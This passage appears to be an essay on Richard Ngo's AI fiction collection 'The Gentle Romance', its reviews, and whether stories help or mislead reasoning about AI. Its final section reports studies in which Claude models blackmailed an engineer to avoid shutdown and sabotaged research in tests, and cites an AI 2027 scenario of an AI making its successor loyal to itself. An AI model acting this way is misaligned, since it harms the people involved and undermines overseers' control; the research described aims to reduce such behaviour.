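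Others disputed the fable's economics. One reader rewrote it so that the ants, who have plenty, feed everyone without vetting them. This leaves no bureaucracy to grow, but it only works if there is enough food for everyone who comes.

### The book

No established newspaper or magazine appears to have reviewed *The Gentle Romance* when it came out as a book. The most prominent praise comes from its publicity material. On the publisher's NetGalley listing, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman writes that the stories "push me to think bigger". The novelist Hannu Rajaniemi also endorsed the book.

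Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, recommended the collection in the Recomendo newsletter (*Rewarding sci-fi book*). He compared it to the classic anthologies of his youth and said he found more insights per page than in any book he had read in a long while.

The fullest review, in Simply Thought, gave the book four out of five. The reviewer, who had received a free copy, most enjoyed the engineering in "Tinker" and "Succession", where "there are numbers, they add up correctly". That praise is too generous to "Succession", whose fuel and energy figures have problems. The reviewer thought the opening story, "From the Archives", dragged and spent a long time setting up a world that soon ended. "Trojan Sky", a horror story, seemed "similarly alien and slow".

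By February 2026, 24 people had rated the book on Goodreads, and 20 of them gave it four or five stars. Only eight had written reviews, including the Simply Thought reviewer. Four of the eight had received free copies, and a fifth had been reading Ngo for eight years and counted him among the top five writers on AI. The reviews were generally positive but agreed on little else. The opening story bored the Simply Thought reviewer but took another reader "by the collar". A third liked the stories about machines taking control, but found that parables such as "The King and the Golem" broke their immersion. The reader who wrote the shortest review thought Ngo was trying to write like Ted Chiang, a much-admired writer of philosophical science fiction, and falling short.

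Most of the people who have written about the stories already followed AI, so unfamiliarity with uploads and hiveminds probably doesn't explain why they disagreed about whether the hero of "The Gentle Romance" had died. But their familiarity with AI also makes their praise less informative. The Simply Thought reviewer was delighted by how closely the stories matched the reviewer's own expectations, and then recommended the book to people outside AI as a way to learn what insiders think is coming. It is unclear whether the book works for those readers, and nobody seems to have compared what readers believed before and after reading it.

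Deane Barker wrote the only detailed account of the book not working for a reader. He picked it up because of Kelly's recommendation and gave up about three quarters of the way through. He thought he might have understood one story, about a worker who abuses his AI agents, and felt bad about the rest. He complained that Ngo tells readers as little as possible and leaves them to figure out the details, a criticism similar to that of the friend with the fifty comments.

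## Does fiction help or mislead people who reason about AI?

People thinking about the future of AI can use a story to find a possibility they had missed, estimate how likely it is, or persuade others to take it seriously. A story can be good for one of these purposes and bad for another, which may be why Eliezer Yudkowsky has written both a well-known attack on arguing from fiction and a warm defence of writing it.

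### Finding possibilities

In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky (2007) complained that more than half the time he brought up advanced AI, people answered with *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. They don't believe the films, but they still use them as fictional evidence, citing the nuclear war that a very smart AI causes in *The Terminator* as if it had really happened.

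Yudkowsky once caught himself treating fiction as evidence. Someone had cited an unimpressive character in a Vernor Vinge novel as a sign that brain-computer interfaces wouldn't add much to intelligence. Yudkowsky indignantly replied that the man had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was defending the abilities of a fictional character.

Yudkowsky also objects to using films even as a starting point. Each bit of evidence halves the number of possibilities, so picking out one future from $2^{100}$ equally likely ones takes 100 bits, and 98 of those are needed just to narrow the field to four candidates. Someone who opens by asking whether AIs will put us in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, has singled out one candidate without any of that evidence. Ngo also thinks the hard part is coming up with the hypothesis, but Yudkowsky objects that a film supplies one without the evidence needed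 to single it out.

Wei Dai (2010), in *Fictional Evidence vs. Fictional Insight*, replied that fiction can provide insight even if it can't provide much evidence. A reasoner with unlimited computing power would consider every hypothesis, but people overlook some that deserve a serious probability, and a novel can draw their attention to one. A commenter objected that in a sane world people would use serious analysis for this, since "what could happen" is a better question than what would make an entertaining setting. The person he was answering agreed, but pointed out that most of them would never have encountered certain futuristic ideas if they had waited for the serious studies.

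Dai seems right about this use of fiction, because a bad hypothesis does little harm if people check it. The bigger problem is the hypotheses that never appear in fiction. Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked when anyone last saw a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct and nothing replaces it. That may be much more probable than heroes beating an army of robots, but it makes a less entertaining film. Ngo's AI autofiction partly avoids this problem, since the probe in "Succession" can keep narrating with no humans nearby. But the probe needs a point of view, which introduces a different bias.

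In *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction*, an essay for SFRA Review, Walton looked at about a decade of mostly short fiction and found that most of the writers had ignored machine learning, the statistical training on large datasets that produces nearly all current AI. They still asked the questions of twentieth-century science fiction, such as whether machines can feel, whether they will rebel, and whether people can upload their minds. Even Peter Watts, who insists in "Malak" that his autonomous weapon feels nothing, has it hesitate and seem uncertain. Many of the harms that concern Walton have no human equivalent. A writer who models AI on oppressed workers will probably leave out harms that don't resemble an uprising, such as the carbon emissions from training a model.

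Stories can also reinforce mistakes that readers already make. In Jeff Hewitt's "The Big Four vs. ORWELL", a language model contains the complete text of everything it was trained on. Real models generally don't, but many people think they do, and those readers won't notice that Hewitt invented this.

Some of this criticism doesn't apply to Ngo, because the meta-self in "The Gentle Romance" is recognisably a product of machine learning. But uploading is on Walton's list of old preoccupations, and the probe in "Succession" calls itself "I" throughout. Walton has little sympathy for AI safety as a field, but the novelist Max Harms, who works in it, makes a similar complaint. He counts "approximately zero" stories grounded in the AI that now exists.

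### Estimating how likely they are

An author has to be specific, and every specific detail makes a story less probable. Suppose a novelist describes a future with five steps:

1. An AI company automates its own research.
2. The government takes over the project.
3. A rival country steals the model.
4. The two countries come close to war.
5. They sign a treaty.

If each step is 80% likely given the ones before it, the probability of the whole story is

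$$P(A_1)\,P(A_2 \mid A_1)\cdots P(A_5 \mid A_1,\dots,A_4) = 0.8^5 \approx 0.33.$$

The whole story will probably not happen, even though each step is likely. A sixth, equally likely step would lower the story's probability to 26%. The novelist may still have chosen the most likely single path, since all the futures in which the company never automates its research add up to only 20%, and those that follow the plot until the treaty falls through add up to about 8%. So a story can be more likely than any of its rivals and still probably not happen. A broad claim such as "AI goes badly" can be likely even if every particular story about it is improbable, because it can come true in many ways.

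People often judge a detailed description more likely than a less detailed one that includes it. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983) described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the feminist bank teller, even though every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Some students may have taken "bank teller" to mean one who isn't a feminist, but 57% of another group still made the error when the first option added "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement".

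Tversky and Kahneman also tested 115 people at a forecasting conference in 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Their average was 0.14%. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two powers would suspend relations. Their average was 0.47%, more than three times as high, even though this outcome requires both the suspension and an invasion. The invasion gave them a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to believe. Each participant saw only one version, much as someone reading a story doesn't see it with half the details removed.

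People make this error less often when they think in counts instead of percentages. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one, 65% of respondents gave the second group a higher figure. When they asked instead how many men out of 100 belonged to each group, only 25% did. Readers of a story about AI could similarly picture 100 futures and ask how many contain each plot point.

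Imagining something can also change how likely it seems, even without extra details. Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter (1982), in *Self-Relevant Scenarios as Mediators of Likelihood Estimates and Compliance*, found that people who imagined an event happening to them, such as being arrested, then thought it more likely to happen. In another of their experiments, researchers went from door to door telling some residents about the benefits of cable television and asking others to imagine enjoying those benefits. Later, about 20% of the first group subscribed, compared with 47% of the second. (Subscribing isn't a probability judgement, but it does suggest that the effect can reach people's decisions.)

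Imagining something can also make it seem less likely, if it is hard to imagine. Steven Sherman and colleagues (1985), in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, asked students to imagine having a made-up illness. Students thought they were more likely to catch it when its symptoms were familiar, like headaches, and less likely when they were vague, like an inflamed liver. So a story about a hivemind could make hiveminds seem less likely to readers who find the story baffling.

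Authors can't fix this by putting the uncertainty into the story. Yudkowsky wrote that a character can be ignorant, but the author can't say "I don't know." As a joke, he gave his hero a weapon that is a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20%, and a black disc from the ruins of Stonehenge with 45%.

Liu (2026), in *Why Science Fiction Can't Predict the Future*, argues that "stories always turn effects into causes" and uses early cars as an example. Around 1900, about 40% of American cars ran on steam, 38% on electricity and 22% on petrol. Steam was familiar and had plenty of skilled engineers. Electric cars were clean and started instantly, and Thomas Edison was working on their batteries. Petrol cars were loud, and starting one by hand could injure you. Historians have since offered hundreds of plausible reasons why petrol won, from Texan oil to the electric starter, but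 nobody in 1900 knew which of them would matter. A novelist would have had to choose a winner and then build a world in which that choice looked inevitable.

This is a strong argument against treating a novel as a forecast but a weaker one against forecasting, because someone in 1900 could reasonably have given each engine a one-in-three chance.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a scenario forecast, a dated story meant as a serious estimate of what may happen. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published it in April 2025. Kokotajlo, like Ngo, had worked on governance at OpenAI. In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds a series of AI agents that take over more and more of its research. The story then splits into two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which people slow it down. Separate supplements contain the models behind the dates.

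Most of Ngo's stories have no dates, and "The Gentle Romance" could begin in almost any year after somebody invents the glasses. This makes them hard to refute, whereas someone who doubts *AI 2027* can find the number they disagree with and change it. Its supplements can also give a range of possible dates, which the narrative can't. *AI 2027* says in a footnote that its story was close to the authors' mode, or single most likely timing, and that their median dates were somewhat later. This is the same situation as in the five-step example, but the footnote was less prominent than the year in the title.

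In June 2025, the pseudonymous physicist titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. One of the main targets was a curve for the length of task that AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. In one version of the model, each doubling of that length takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes time $T$, then all the doublings together take

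$$T + 0.9\,T + 0.9^2\,T + \cdots = \frac{T}{1-0.9} = 10\,T.$$

If the first doubling takes six months, AI on this curve could do tasks of unlimited length within five years, whether it starts with tasks that take a person an hour or a second. The curve makes an early date almost unavoidable, and titotal thought the choice of curve was not justified well enough.

Eli Lifland, one of the authors, accepted several of the corrections but defended the acceleration. He argued that an AI able to do everything people can do, however long it takes, would have no limit on task length, and ordinary exponential growth never gets there in a finite time. This is a decent reason to expect the trend to speed up at some point, but not to conclude that each doubling should be 10% faster or that the speedup has already begun.

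At the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*, published a replacement model. It put the full automation of coding roughly three years later than the old one, mainly because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. A story that people have already read is much harder to revise than a model. Harms has talked to many people with no technical background who finished *AI 2027* but would never have read a technical paper half as long, and they will probably remember the plot better than the correction.

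### Persuading other people

Elizabeth Cox, founder of the production company Should We Studio, thinks this power to hold attention is a good reason to tell stories. She argues that many things that will shape the future are outside the Overton window, the range of ideas the public and policymakers will consider, simply because they sound weird. Stories can make them familiar. Her argument relies partly on the mere-exposure effect, people's tendency to warm to things they encounter repeatedly, so she doesn't expect any single story to have much effect on its own.

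Her best examples come from climate change. Grant Jacobsen (2011), in *The Al Gore Effect*, compared US postcodes within ten miles of a cinema showing *An Inconvenient Truth* with those further away. Purchases of voluntary carbon offsets rose by about 50% in the nearby postcodes over the next two months, but there was little sign that the new buyers bought again a year later. Cox admits that studies like this have problems. An obvious one for her purposes is that *An Inconvenient Truth* is a documentary. The study shows that a film can move people to act, but leaves open whether an invented story can do the same and whether the effect lasts.

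Harms tells how Ronald Reagan watched *War Games*, a film about a teenage hacker who nearly starts a nuclear war, and ordered a review of computer security that found the problem was much worse than he had thought. This was a good use of fictional evidence, because Reagan took a question from the film and asked people who knew about real computers to answer it. Fiction once misled Harms himself. He told an important person at a party that Disney doesn't own Disney World, having forgotten that he had read this in a science fiction novel years earlier.

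*(Moral) Truth in Fiction?* (Yudkowsky, 2009) defends fiction as a means of moral persuasion, taking up the idea that nonfiction communicates knowledge while fiction communicates experience. The economist Robin Hanson had objected to one of Yudkowsky's stories because a good writer can shift readers' moral beliefs by choosing which dilemmas they see and in what order. Hanson preferred academic philosophy, where "sneaky persuasion" is harder. Yudkowsky answered that abstract arguments are, if anything, easier to abuse. Anyone can write that slavery is good for the slave, but it's much harder to write a believable story in which it is. He called *Uncle Tom's Cabin* a valid argument against slavery, because people's ability to feel someone else's suffering is part of how they make moral judgements.

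He added that if enslaved people had had no inner experience, the novel would have deceived everyone it moved. Harriet Beecher Stowe was writing about people who could describe slavery themselves, and some did. But nobody can yet check whether a copy like Liza in "Lentando" would have an inner life, or what merging into a hivemind would be like. A reader who comes away from Ngo's stories believing that copies suffer has only learned what Ngo assumed. The stories can still show what would be at stake if he is right.

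Experience is also a poor guide to quantity. In a debate about whether it is worse to torture one person or to put a dust speck in the eyes of an unimaginably large number of people, someone wrote a short story about the torture victim. Yudkowsky replied that the proper answer would be an equally enormous number of stories about dust specks, and tried to post a thousand lines of "DUST SPECK", but the mailing software stopped him. "The Witness" has a milder version of this problem, since the reader follows one copy at a time and only hears about the other fifty thousand.

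Liu values stories for the metaphors they leave behind. He sees science fiction as a modern mythology and thinks *Frankenstein* matters even though it fails as a prediction. But metaphors can also mislead, as one of his own examples shows. People still call modern surveillance "Big Brother", although much of it is done by companies to which they gave up their privacy for convenience. Taking the metaphor seriously can lead people to focus on the state and overlook the data that companies collect through their phones.

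### AI models as readers

Language models learn from text that includes stories about AI, and ordinary pretraining doesn't mark those stories as untrue. Generalising from fiction is a mistake when people do it, but researchers have started using the same kind of generalisation to change how models behave.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. It concludes that the safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chat, so in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on what it had learned from its original training text. The model treated the test as a dramatic story and acted like the AIs that often appear in such stories. In a related test about sabotaging research, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

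So they had a model write stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. They trained a base model on 14 million tokens (words or parts of words) of these stories, then on a generic set of chats. In tests, it misbehaved significantly less often than a model trained only on the chats, even though the stories weren't about blackmail or anything else like the test scenarios.

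In a larger experiment, the team used about 12,000 stories, many of them about ordinary difficult conversations. The narration described the AI's reasons and state of mind, including how it set boundaries and handled self-criticism. Adding the stories to other documents about the constitution cut misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% with a large set of documents and stories together, so that drop can't be attributed to the stories alone.

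The researchers don't know which features of the stories matter, and think that any stories about kind, ethical AIs might work. But a separate experiment suggests that it matters whether the AI gives its reasons. Training on about 10,000 examples in which the AI resisted a similar temptation only reduced misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. When the AI also explained its values in the examples, the rate fell to about 3%.

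*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested how writing about AI affects models trained on it. The study trained small models, with 6.9 billion parameters, from scratch and varied only the text about AI in their training data. Each model then chose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of invented situations. One situation came from a passage in *AI 2027* in which an AI plans to make its successor loyal to itself. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices before any safety training.

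| Training text | Questions matched by synthetic documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

The held-out questions are the better test, because the researchers had generated thousands of documents about situations like those in the other questions. On the held-out questions, the good examples still had a very large effect and the bad ones had none. After the usual further training, the model trained on extra misaligned examples behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later. This makes it hard to argue that writers should stop publishing stories about dangerous AI, although the filtered model's result suggests that the existing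 mix of writing about AI does some harm.

Neither team isolated fiction from the web, and the documents added in the second study included research papers and news articles as well as science fiction. Both teams also used far more text than one author could write. *The Gentle Romance* is probably about 100,000 tokens long. Tice and colleagues added about five billion tokens of examples during the main stage of pretraining, the equivalent of 50,000 such books, while Kutasov and colleagues got their first result with the equivalent of about 140.
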